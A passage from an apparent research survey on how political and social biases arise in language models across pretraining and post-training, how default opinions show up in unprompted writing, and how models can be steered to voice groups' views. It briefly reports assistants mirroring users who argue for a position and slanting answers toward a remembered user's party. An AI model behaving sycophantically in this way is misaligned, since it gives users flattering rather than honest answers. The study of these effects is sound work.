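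Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, repeating each combination three times with different random settings. They then tested the trained models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared instruction datasets gave the same result.

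Political opinions may behave differently from the reasoning errors in this study, and its main experiment used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and only approximates full fine-tuning. Still, Itzhak and colleagues suggest that a base model can seem neutral yet carry a bias from pretraining, which shows only once the model has learned to answer questions. On one test of whether a plausible conclusion affects a model's judgment of an argument, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, close to no bias. After their original instruction training, they scored −0.32 and 0.50.

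A bias can also persist through training on subjects where nobody would think to correct it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested an open model, Olmo-3-7B, at each stage of its training with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice. Asked for a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned version chose the monarch every time. They then put each request in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model usually still gave its most common answer, and shallow otherwise.

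| Stage of Olmo-3-7B | Requests with a deep bias | Requests with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many shallow biases and few deep ones. The deepest biases in the fine-tuned model matched the pretrained model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. Deep biases were also harder to remove. When Vo and colleagues trained the model further to give more varied answers, the share of requests with a deep bias fell by 4.5 percentage points and the share with a shallow one by 10.3. These results concern topics such as butterflies rather than politics, but the distinction might explain some of the disagreement about where political leans come from. Researchers who ask each question in only one way will mostly pick up shallow biases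 and tend to find that post-training created them.

### Evidence that post-training creates values

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that bias for or against countries begins in post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model read about clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and picked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

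The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On a log-odds scale where zero is neutral, the base model scored −0.15 for favour towards China, which wasn't significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The preference didn't depend entirely on what the model had learned about the real China. Among eight invented countries, the chat version favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least.

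In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's location. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and all the Chinese models except 01.AI's Yi became more favourable. But only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. The other three Chinese models finished near neutral or slightly unfavourable.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge weaknesses in this result. Six of the seven models fit the pattern, but a split at least as lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the count isn't statistically significant. A test that also used the size of the shifts was significant. Two of the base models are also doubtful. GLM's behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some instruction training, and Mistral's put almost no probability on either permitted answer. Without those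 two pairs, four out of five fit the pattern.

It is also hard to tell whether post-training created the preferences or only made them visible. A base model that picked answers by their letter, as many do, would look perfectly neutral once the researchers averaged its answers over both orders of the countries. Bladon and Bent accept that a base model might have a preference their test can't bring out, much like the latent bias Itzhak and colleagues describe.

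When Qwen first explained its reasoning in a sentence or two, the odds in China's favour fell from 18:1 to about 2.3:1. Although Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, a standing instruction to be as neutral as possible, whichever countries were involved, only partly removed its preference. The preference fell by 56% on the question about more justified conduct and by 36% on the other.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Post-training includes example answers, ratings and safety training, some of it written by other models, and Bladon and Bent couldn't separate the effects of each. They also couldn't tell whether Alibaba wanted a model that favours China or got one as a side effect.

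A more direct way to test post-training is to fine-tune the same base model on different instruction data and see how its answers change. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four open base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They fine-tuned each model on either Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers, or WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots. They tested the models with 550 questions from PRISM on 11 contested topics, and used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

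On immigration, training on Alpaca raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of support by 0.15 and barely changed its neutrality. Training on WildChat raised the same model's neutrality by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. These changes match the datasets. Among the examples that Bhatia and colleagues matched to their topics, 67% of Alpaca's supported the topic and 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which was known for not taking sides, so one company's caution can pass to other developers' models.

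People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a view on immigration, so a model can pick up a value in post-training without anyone choosing it. Developers have less of an excuse for missing such a value, though, because an instruction dataset is far smaller than a pretraining corpus and they could search it for slanted answers. Alpaca's effect may also be a general habit of agreeing, since its examples were supportive across topics and a model that has learned to be agreeable will seem to favour whatever it is asked about.

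Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular sets of comparisons and concluded that this changed the models' values very little, but their figures are more mixed. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, a larger change than Alpaca had produced on immigration. On abortion, support changed by 0.11 or less. They attribute the small effects to the preferred and rejected answers taking much the same stance and differing mainly in style. In terms of the formula, the raters were indifferent between the stances, so the odds stayed the same.

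To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same stance as better. The results on immigration depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, raised support by 0.53 when supportive answers were preferred. When opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a reward model, changed support by at most 0.02 in either direction, but had more effect when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

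The formula gives the ideal result for both methods, so the contrast between them shows how far real training can fall short of it. A developer probably chooses an algorithm for its cost and performance, but the choice can therefore also affect how much of an earlier leaning survives.

The developer of the Olmo models publishes a version from each training stage, so researchers can compare a model's values between stages. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranked 265 values in Olmo-3-7B using 43,960 requests, each of which pulled an answer towards one of two values. The ranking changed most during the supervised fine-tuning that made the model an assistant and during preference training. It changed little in the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose during fine-tuning, which included safety examples. Safety-related values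 fell again during preference training, even though the developer had curated the comparisons used in that stage.

Much of this may reflect how often the model refused requests. The test often counted a refusal as the strongest expression of a value, such as respect for intellectual property, so a model that refused more would seem to have acquired a whole set of values. In a second test, the researchers used requests that models seldom refuse, and values related to safety still tended to rise and fall together.

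A larger model in the same family changed in the opposite direction. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning did not increase OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options, but that the preference rose sharply during preference training. OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, went through the same stages and did not acquire the preference. The comparisons used in preference training ranked chat answers for the Instruct model, which rewarded good conduct, while for the Think model they ranked a strong reasoner's work above a weak one's. The two OLMo studies used different tests and model sizes, so they don't show how preference training affects safety in general. But the contrast between the two 32B models supports the idea that the content of the comparisons matters more than the name of the stage.

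Pretraining could still contribute a lot. Ceron and colleagues found that the instruction data for Olmo 3 leaned further left than its pretraining text, but that the model's policy positions already closely matched the pretraining text before any post-training. Fine-tuning on data with the same slant could reinforce an inherited lean, and measuring only the change during fine-tuning would then overstate that stage's influence.

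### Smaller skews and hidden ones

Post-training can also weaken a skew without reversing it. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 open models on sentences that differed only in a name. One sentence described a country whose ambitious policy plan fell apart when its partners asked for proof of funding. The right label was "not credible" whether the country was Sweden or Algeria, so any difference in a model's answers had to come from the name.

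Both base and instruction-tuned models treated left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones, and Western countries more favourably than the Global South. The average size of the bias was 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in tuned ones, a very small difference relative to the spread of the scores (an effect size of 0.086). The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same pair for a comparison between languages, so the shared direction of the bias is the more useful finding.

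This is hard to reconcile with Bladon and Bent's neutral base models, since Elbouanani and colleagues also tested base models and found the larger biases there. The different tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. A model labelling a sentence has a text to work from, while a model deciding who was justified in an invented clash has little except the names and the letters. Elbouanani and colleagues also included much larger models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, and found stronger biases in the larger ones.

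A skew might also seem to disappear because the model has learned to recognise the test. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models and about 2,000 people to judge short descriptions of imaginary people. In one task, respondents played a landlord and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. The descriptions varied several characteristics at once, which makes it harder for human respondents to guess what the researchers are looking for.

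Human respondents rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, and the tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. On this evidence alone, post-training seems to have removed the prejudice and slightly overcorrected.

Weeber and colleagues then gave the models the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which includes questions whose text doesn't contain the answer. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of replying that it can't tell. A score of zero means no bias, and higher scores mean more stereotyped answers.

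| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 10.9 | 3.7 |

Weeber and colleagues write that tuning reduced bias on this benchmark, but these scores support that only for Qwen. The two small base models may have scored low only because they answered almost at random, which wouldn't favour stereotypes. There is clearer evidence that the tuned models still had some bias, including Llama 3.1 70B, whose overall score was the same before and after tuning.

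Their explanation is that words such as "trans" trigger responses the model learned in post-training, while less obvious tests still reveal the older associations. They didn't train any models to check this, but they cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues that found something similar for race. Models showed little prejudice when the prompt named a person's race but a good deal when it only implied race through African American English, particularly after training on human feedback.

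Some stereotypes hardly change in the later stages of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often the small open model OLMo 2 1B assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference. The model scored 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after preference training and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Because the test compares probabilities rather than written answers, it doesn't measure whether the model would respond to a sensitive question with care.

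The same thing could happen with political views. A developer might train an assistant to stay neutral when a user asks what it thinks of rent control, but leave its briefings slanted by the order of their points. Researchers who used a questionnaire to ask for the assistant's opinion would get the neutral answer and miss the slant.

### The experiment that would decide

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the researchers measured different things. Lerner and Yvon measured fluency, Christian and colleagues measured preferences among single words, Bladon and Bent measured forced choices, and Bhatia and colleagues measured the stance of written answers. One model could produce all these results. It might predict tenants' leaflets easily because its corpus contained thousands of them, and its reward model might score "home" above "profit" for the same reason.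 If its fine-tuning examples were balanced, it could still write balanced briefings. Pretraining would then explain the fluency and the word preferences, and post-training would explain the stance of the written answers.

The researchers also held different things fixed. Christian and colleagues used the same comparisons with different starting models and found that the starting model matters. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model different instruction data and found that the instruction data matters. Both findings can be right, but neither shows which has more influence on a lean that users would encounter.

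To find out whether training for obedience removes inherited values, researchers would have to pretrain the same model on different corpora and then give each version identical post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as "costly and unrealistic". A test on rent control, for example, would need two corpora that differed only in how much of the writing on housing favoured tenants. Each of the two base models would then go through two kinds of post-training, one with balanced examples about housing and one with none. Researchers would repeat every combination several times, to allow for chance, and compare a few hundred ordinary briefings from each finished assistant.

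If the briefings differed by corpus only when post-training left out housing, inherited leans would survive mainly because developers hadn't covered the subject, and developers could remove them by covering it. If the briefings differed even after post-training on the balanced examples, the leans would be harder to remove, and the developer would be less to blame for them. If the briefings didn't differ by corpus at all, the leans in today's assistants would have to come from post-training.

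An experiment by Waight and colleagues partly tests whether training for obedience removes inherited values. A small Llama model kept a slant from Chinese government scripts after instruction training, so an inherited slant can survive at least one round of such training. But the training was in English, not the language of the scripts, and no preference training followed. Both conditions would have helped the slant survive.

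A company could study its own assistant much more cheaply, since it already has a copy of the model from each stage of training. Even a base model can continue a text, so the company could give every version the same neutral opening paragraph of a briefing on rent control. It could then have each version finish the briefing a few hundred times and see at which stage tenants start to come first.

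## What a user's instruction leaves undecided

Suppose a user types only "Write a 300-word briefing on rent control". The instruction fixes the subject, the length and roughly the kind of text. The assistant has to decide everything else, and each choice can favour one side.

| What the instruction leaves open | A choice that favours tenants | A choice that favours landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Which arguments appear | Displacement, security for families | Less new building, poor maintenance |
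| What comes first | A tenant facing a steep rise | A city where construction has slowed |
| Whose evidence counts | Studies of who stays in their homes | Surveys of economists |
| Which words to use | "Protection" | "Price controls" |
| Which policy is typical | A cap on yearly increases | A freeze lasting decades |
| Whether to take a side | "Limits can help" | "Limits carry serious costs" |

Each of these is a residual default, meaning a value-laden feature of an answer that the user's instruction left undecided. The user can add instructions, but some choices will remain unless the instructions spell out the whole briefing. If there are ten arguments worth making about rent control and a 300-word briefing has room for six, there are 210 possible selections, and 151,200 if the order counts, even before any differences in wording.

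Adding "be balanced" excludes the most one-sided versions but leaves open which positions to balance. A briefing could weigh a rent freeze against a cap on increases, or a cap against no limits at all, and the middle position would differ. It could also give each side equal space, or space in proportion to its support among voters or economists. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which Google's Gemini gave arguments on both sides of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest.

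An editing request leaves choices to the model even though the user supplies the text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of human-written essays even when told to correct only the grammar. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), a small open Llama model, given a message and the request "polish this before I send it", changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The new version is more polite, but it no longer blames anyone. The user had not said whether the blame was a fault to fix or the reason for sending the message.

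### What models write when the user picks no side

IssueBench is the largest measurement so far of the default opinions that models express in writing when the user's instruction leaves the opinion open. Röttger and colleagues began with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and turned some of them into templates such as "write a blog about", keeping the original spelling mistakes. The published version adds two models, the open DeepSeek-V3 and the commercial Grok-3-mini, which also had a consistent default on most issues. The defaults of all ten models were very similar. They differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the others.

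On 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the largest model from each family with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They scored each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour, on a scale from −1 to +1. On average, the models were 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On eight issues they were more extreme than either party's voters. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The website's users are volunteers and 20 issues are a small sample, so these figures are a rough guide to where the models stand among American voters.

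Röttger and colleagues also asked models for texts about each issue "being good" or "being bad". The models usually complied, but often made concessions to the other side. When GPT-4o-mini was asked for favourable texts, most were favourable on 167 of the 212 issues, but on 77 of those they usually mentioned drawbacks too. Models were less likely to write a wholly negative text on request if they were wholly positive about the issue by default (a correlation of −0.58). This weakens the argument that users can override a default, since an override tends to be least complete where the default is strongest. Still, someone who asks for the case for capitalism hasn't told the model to leave out the objections.

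Some of the measured lean may come from the wording of the prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote most favourably about issues that included "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", phrases that few people would write against. It stayed neutral on "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which name a debate instead of a goal. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested for this problem by comparing prompts built from templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in imitation of real ones. For the same model and topic, the neutral templates overstated the lean in whatever direction their wording suggested. Human judges also found Claude's imitations about as realistic as real prompts, and the templates less realistic.

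Wording can't explain every result in IssueBench, because nothing in a neutral request about the death penalty suggests opposing it. The influence of wording is also only partly a flaw in the test, since real users choose their words too. Someone who asks for a briefing on "tenant protections" has already influenced the answer, perhaps without meaning to.

### Slant as readers see it

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. For 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. For example, an Alibaba model's answer included the argument that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness"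 but did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the new answers less biased and trusted them more. This is good evidence that users can change a default with a short instruction, at least if they suspect a slant and think to ask. But Hall also warned that neutral answers might favour the status quo, and that people sometimes see a plain fact as partisan. Perceived slant is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, though it shows what readers notice.

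When OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers replied in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they had set out to study how the models' defaults look to users, "not assess the motivations of AI companies". Someone who thinks imposition must be intentional could accept all their results and still deny that any company had imposed anything.

The Washington Post reused the study's questions in June 2026 and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the most one-sided model, gave exclusively right-leaning arguments only once. According to The Decoder, 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers contained only left-leaning arguments and 57% contained both. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time.

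Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. That is a fair criticism of the figures, since 30 words fit two short arguments at most. But Gemini usually included both sides, so the limit didn't force the other models to be one-sided. They had to choose what to leave out, and a model that drops the landlords' argument from a 30-word answer might well include it in a 300-word briefing. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said the same of Gemini's one-sided answers, although Schaul had asked each model each question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable.

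The two American tests disagree about DeepSeek. Readers in the earlier study found its answers, on average, indistinguishable from neutral, while in the Post's test its model was nearly as one-sided as OpenAI's. The Post tested newer models, allowed shorter answers and relied on a reporter's judgment, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### Why the Swedish results look so different

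In October 2026 a press release announced the results of the Swedish election study under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*. The study and the Post's test measured different things, so their results need not contradict each other, though they seem to.

| | Washington Post | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Sweden |
| Task | Answer a political question in 30 words | Write essays, speeches, posts and other texts about a proposal |
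| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, the May 2026 version |
| Yardstick | Left- and right-leaning arguments, as judged by a reporter | Support for the proposal as worded, compared with the positions of eight parties |
| Result for OpenAI | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Mostly balanced texts on 77 of 107 proposals |

Country accounts for part of the difference, because the Swedish political centre is to the left of the American one. The longer format also gave the models room for a second point of view. OpenAI may have changed its model's behaviour between the two versions.

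The choice of measure may matter most. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 148,302 texts and scored them by whether they supported the proposal in the prompt. On a scale from −2 to +2, the models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that the two most conservative parties strongly favour. Few Swedes would hold both views. The models seem to have gone along with whatever the prompt proposed, as Chalkidis's findings would predict. When the prompt was meant to be neutral, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Since the proposals came from both left and right, supporting all of them would put a model near the middle of Swedish politics even if every text were one-sided.

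The comparison with parties has a similar problem, because the parties' positions could be −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, and its nearest party would be the one with the mildest positions. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant, so Bruinsma and colleagues don't claim that any model supports the Social Democrats. Their results are good evidence that the models had no strong party preference, but they don't establish that the texts were balanced. For example, DeepSeek, one of the five models in the "middle-ground", wrote mostly one-sided support for 38 proposals.

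### When the assistant remembers the user

These tests used models that had no information about the person asking. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and may fill gaps in an instruction with what it has inferred. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied this in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 people let the researchers send questions through their accounts. The researchers sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, to check whether memory changed the answers by more than their usual variation. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) and were not told whether memory had been on.

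With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect from a preliminary analysis. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly differed. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, only two recommended a candidate outright.

The answers moved towards the user's values, so it is hard to say that the developer imposed its own. Nobody asked ChatGPT to take their politics into account, though a defender could call this better obedience, with the assistant filling the gaps as the user would have wanted. But a person who asks how tariffs have affected the country may want the same answer as a neighbour who votes differently. The partisan slant was probably an unintended side effect of OpenAI's decision to build the memory feature.

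A user can have a much larger effect by arguing. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with another language model playing the user. Most of the assistants that seemed to hold a position when asked directly began to mirror the user once the user argued for a position, with Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the two exceptions. Many defaults may therefore matter mainly to people who have no opinion yet, like the person who asked for the briefing on rent control.

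### Whether the defaults change anyone's mind

The experiments on opinionated writing assistants suggest that a residual default could do harm by influencing readers, since the users' own attitudes moved towards the assistant's. But an assistant with a consistent opinion is likely to have more influence than a briefing whose only slant is the order of its points, so these experiments don't show how much ordinary defaults matter.

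A neutral default can also affect what people write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a user study in which extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the writing was not in their own voice. A company that trains its model to avoid taking sides could weaken the opinions its users mean to express.

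*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on deliberate persuasion that covered six topics, including rent control. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about at least one topic, for example by believing in the benefits of rent control. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Among participants who saw no warning beforehand, agreement with their original belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% gave up the belief or switched sides.

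Other participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning cut persuasion by 28%. They also wrote more and argued back more. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI models have biases that companies try to correct.

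This partly supports the view that informed users can protect themselves, but most of the persuasive effect remained even with a strong warning. The warning might also make people resist accurate information, since it didn't address whether the arguments were true. It also described a bias against the reader's own party, whereas a tenant who already supports rent control has less reason to be suspicious of a briefing that agrees with them. A similar warning may therefore do little for users whose views a default reinforces.

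These results measure how much people's views changed, not whether the change was bad for them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing a model's influence with the results of deliberative polls, in which people discuss proposals in randomly assigned small groups and researchers record participants' opinions before and after. It uses 65 proposals from four American polls. If a briefing moved readers in the same direction as a long discussion among citizens, its influence would be easier to defend. But the briefing could still have moved them by leaving out the other side, so the comparison is better at identifying suspicious influence than at ruling it out.

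### What the developers' rules settle

Developers fill some of the gaps on purpose. Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that don't favour any ideology, OpenAI described ChatGPT as "objective by default", and Anthropic has a similar commitment to treat political viewpoints equally. If the companies train their models to follow these rules, the rules cover one of the largest choices in a briefing, which is whether to take a side. A neutral answer then reflects a value the company chose, and users who want a more opinionated assistant can object to that choice.

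Rules this general leave most of the smaller choices to training. A rule to treat viewpoints equally doesn't list the viewpoints, and the Post's question about conquest exposed that gap. Gemini's answer followed a rule of balance more literally than the others did, but many people would think it worse. Hall advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about. They could easily write down that conquest is wrong, but they would also have to decide about the death penalty, which is harder.

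General rules can also miss whole subjects. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports on a study by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans with perfect fairness and still criticise Western leaders more readily than authoritarian ones.

A developer could write more detailed rules, and each one would turn some unchosen values into chosen ones that users can read and dispute. For example, one rule might require briefings on contested policies to begin by defining the policy. That would determine the first sentence of the briefing on rent control, but the second would still depend on training.

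## Whether a model can be made to speak for a chosen group

Steering means getting a model to express the views of a specified group, by prompt or by further training. For example, a landlord who dislikes the default briefing on rent control could ask for one written as a landlord would write it. If the assistant does that well, the default hardly constrains the landlord, which supports the companies' defenders when they argue that users can override it. Their argument is weaker if the assistant produces a caricature of a landlord's views or changes only the first sentence of the default briefing. Researchers usually test steering with the same kinds of survey that they use to measure defaults.

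### How to steer a model

The simplest method is to put an identity in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on OpinionQA. For party membership, for example, they gave the model a survey question with the answer already filled in, a short biography that mentioned the party, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Debevc and colleagues also varied the amount of detail, from a political label alone to several sentences about the persona's economic and social principles.

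A user can also switch languages, such as by asking a question in Russian to get Russian opinions, but the translated questions in GlobalOpinionQA showed that this is unreliable. In Debevc and colleagues' tests of open models, changing the language moved a persona's score on the Political Compass but seldom made one persona look like another.

Researchers can fine-tune a model on survey answers. They give it a prompt that names a group and asks a survey question, then adjust the model's parameters until the probability it gives each answer is close to the percentage of the group that chose it.

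The fourth method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a word. Researchers typically run the model on examples from two political sides, average the activations for each side, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model answers, which pushes it towards one side. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a method of this kind on open models and reliably shifted their answers on the Political Compass test in several languages, though moving a score to the right is easier than matching the opinions of actual conservatives.

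Someone typing into a commercial assistant can normally use only the first two methods, since the others require access to the model's parameters or a service that changes them.

### The first steering experiments

Santurkar and colleagues steered nine commercial models towards 22 American groups on 500 contentious questions. For each question they kept the result from whichever of three prompts came closest to the group's real answers. This favoured the models, because a user couldn't pick the best prompt without already knowing the poll results. Even so, the improvements were modest, and one model, ada, didn't improve. Steering usually helped every group by about the same amount, so the groups that a model had matched worst were still matched less well than the others.

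Durmus and colleagues seemed to have more success with countries. When they asked Anthropic's assistant how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country. But its answers to individual questions could still be badly wrong, such as when they asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable.

| | "Morally unacceptable" | "Morally acceptable" |
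|---|---|---|
| Model, asked how a Russian would respond | 73.9% | 0.5% |
| Russians | about 31% | 42.1% |

Without a country in the prompt, the model put only 0.8% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and most of it on "depends on the situation". When asked about a Russian, it cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity to justify its answer. Americans called such sex unacceptable about as often as Russians did, so the model's answers reflected a national difference that did not exist on this question.

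### Matching the average and missing the disagreement

A model that speaks for a group might match the group's average opinion, how much its members disagree, or how they describe themselves. It can do one of these well and another badly.

The invented poll on how much rent limits help tenants shows how the first two can differ. Suppose the answers are numbered from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"), and someone tells a model to answer as a landlord.

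| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Steered model | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.8 | 0.40 |

The steered model's average answer is identical to the landlords' average. Its OpinionQA score against landlords is 0.83, up from 0.57 for the unsteered model in the earlier example. But 35% of landlords chose an answer that the steered model never gives. A journalist who had it write comments from twenty landlords would get about sixteen mild sceptics and four mild supporters, but nobody who thinks the limits are useless or help a great deal.

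A multiple-choice survey can't show whether a model sounds like a landlord. The model could get all four percentages right, yet the landlords it imitates might all begin by mentioning their rental income, while real ones talk about a broken boiler or a tenant who has been there for twenty years.

### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists have a practical interest in this question because simulated respondents would be much cheaper than real ones. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with introducing these "silicon samples" in 2023. They wrote short first-person biographies based on real participants in American election surveys, gave them to GPT-3, and had it complete a sentence about how the person had voted. The simulated voters gave Donald Trump about 43% of the two-party vote in 2016, compared with 48% among the real participants. The biographies included party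 and ideology, which largely predict a vote by themselves, and GPT-3's predictions were much worse for independents who leaned towards neither party.

Another group of political scientists then gave ChatGPT similar biographies and had it rate groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to those of the real participants, but ChatGPT's ratings varied less, and its simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real ones. The researchers also estimated how traits such as age and education were related to the ratings. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from those based on the human ratings, and about a third of that 48% had the opposite sign. The same prompt gave different results in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

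Simulated answers often vary too little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large comparison in which simulated versions of particular people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes. Language models may not be the only cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared them with a random forest, a standard statistical prediction method. The random forest kept 72% of the variance in people's answers, and the language models kept between 67% and 85%. Any method that predicts a person's answer from a few facts tends to guess near the average. The loss of variance was small on partisan questions and severe on questions of personal judgment, where a few facts about someone reveal less.

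Post-training seems to make the problem worse. *Emulate or Estimate?* compared three open base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew poll. In one task, emulation, each model answered many times in its own words as a member of a group, and another model sorted the answers into the poll's categories. In the other, estimation, each model stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average error for the largest pair of models, measured by Wasserstein distance (lower is better).

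| | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| An even split across the options | 0.582 | 0.582 |

When the post-trained model answered as a member of the group, it was less accurate than an even split, but it estimated the group's percentages better than the base model did. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model tested only on this estimation task, did better still, with an error of 0.267. A model can therefore have fairly accurate information about a group's opinions and still answer inaccurately as one of its members.

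The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. This may help explain why GPT-3, a base model, imitated voters better than ChatGPT did. But the poll dates from 2019 and covers only economics, and the comparison between base and post-trained versions included only open models.

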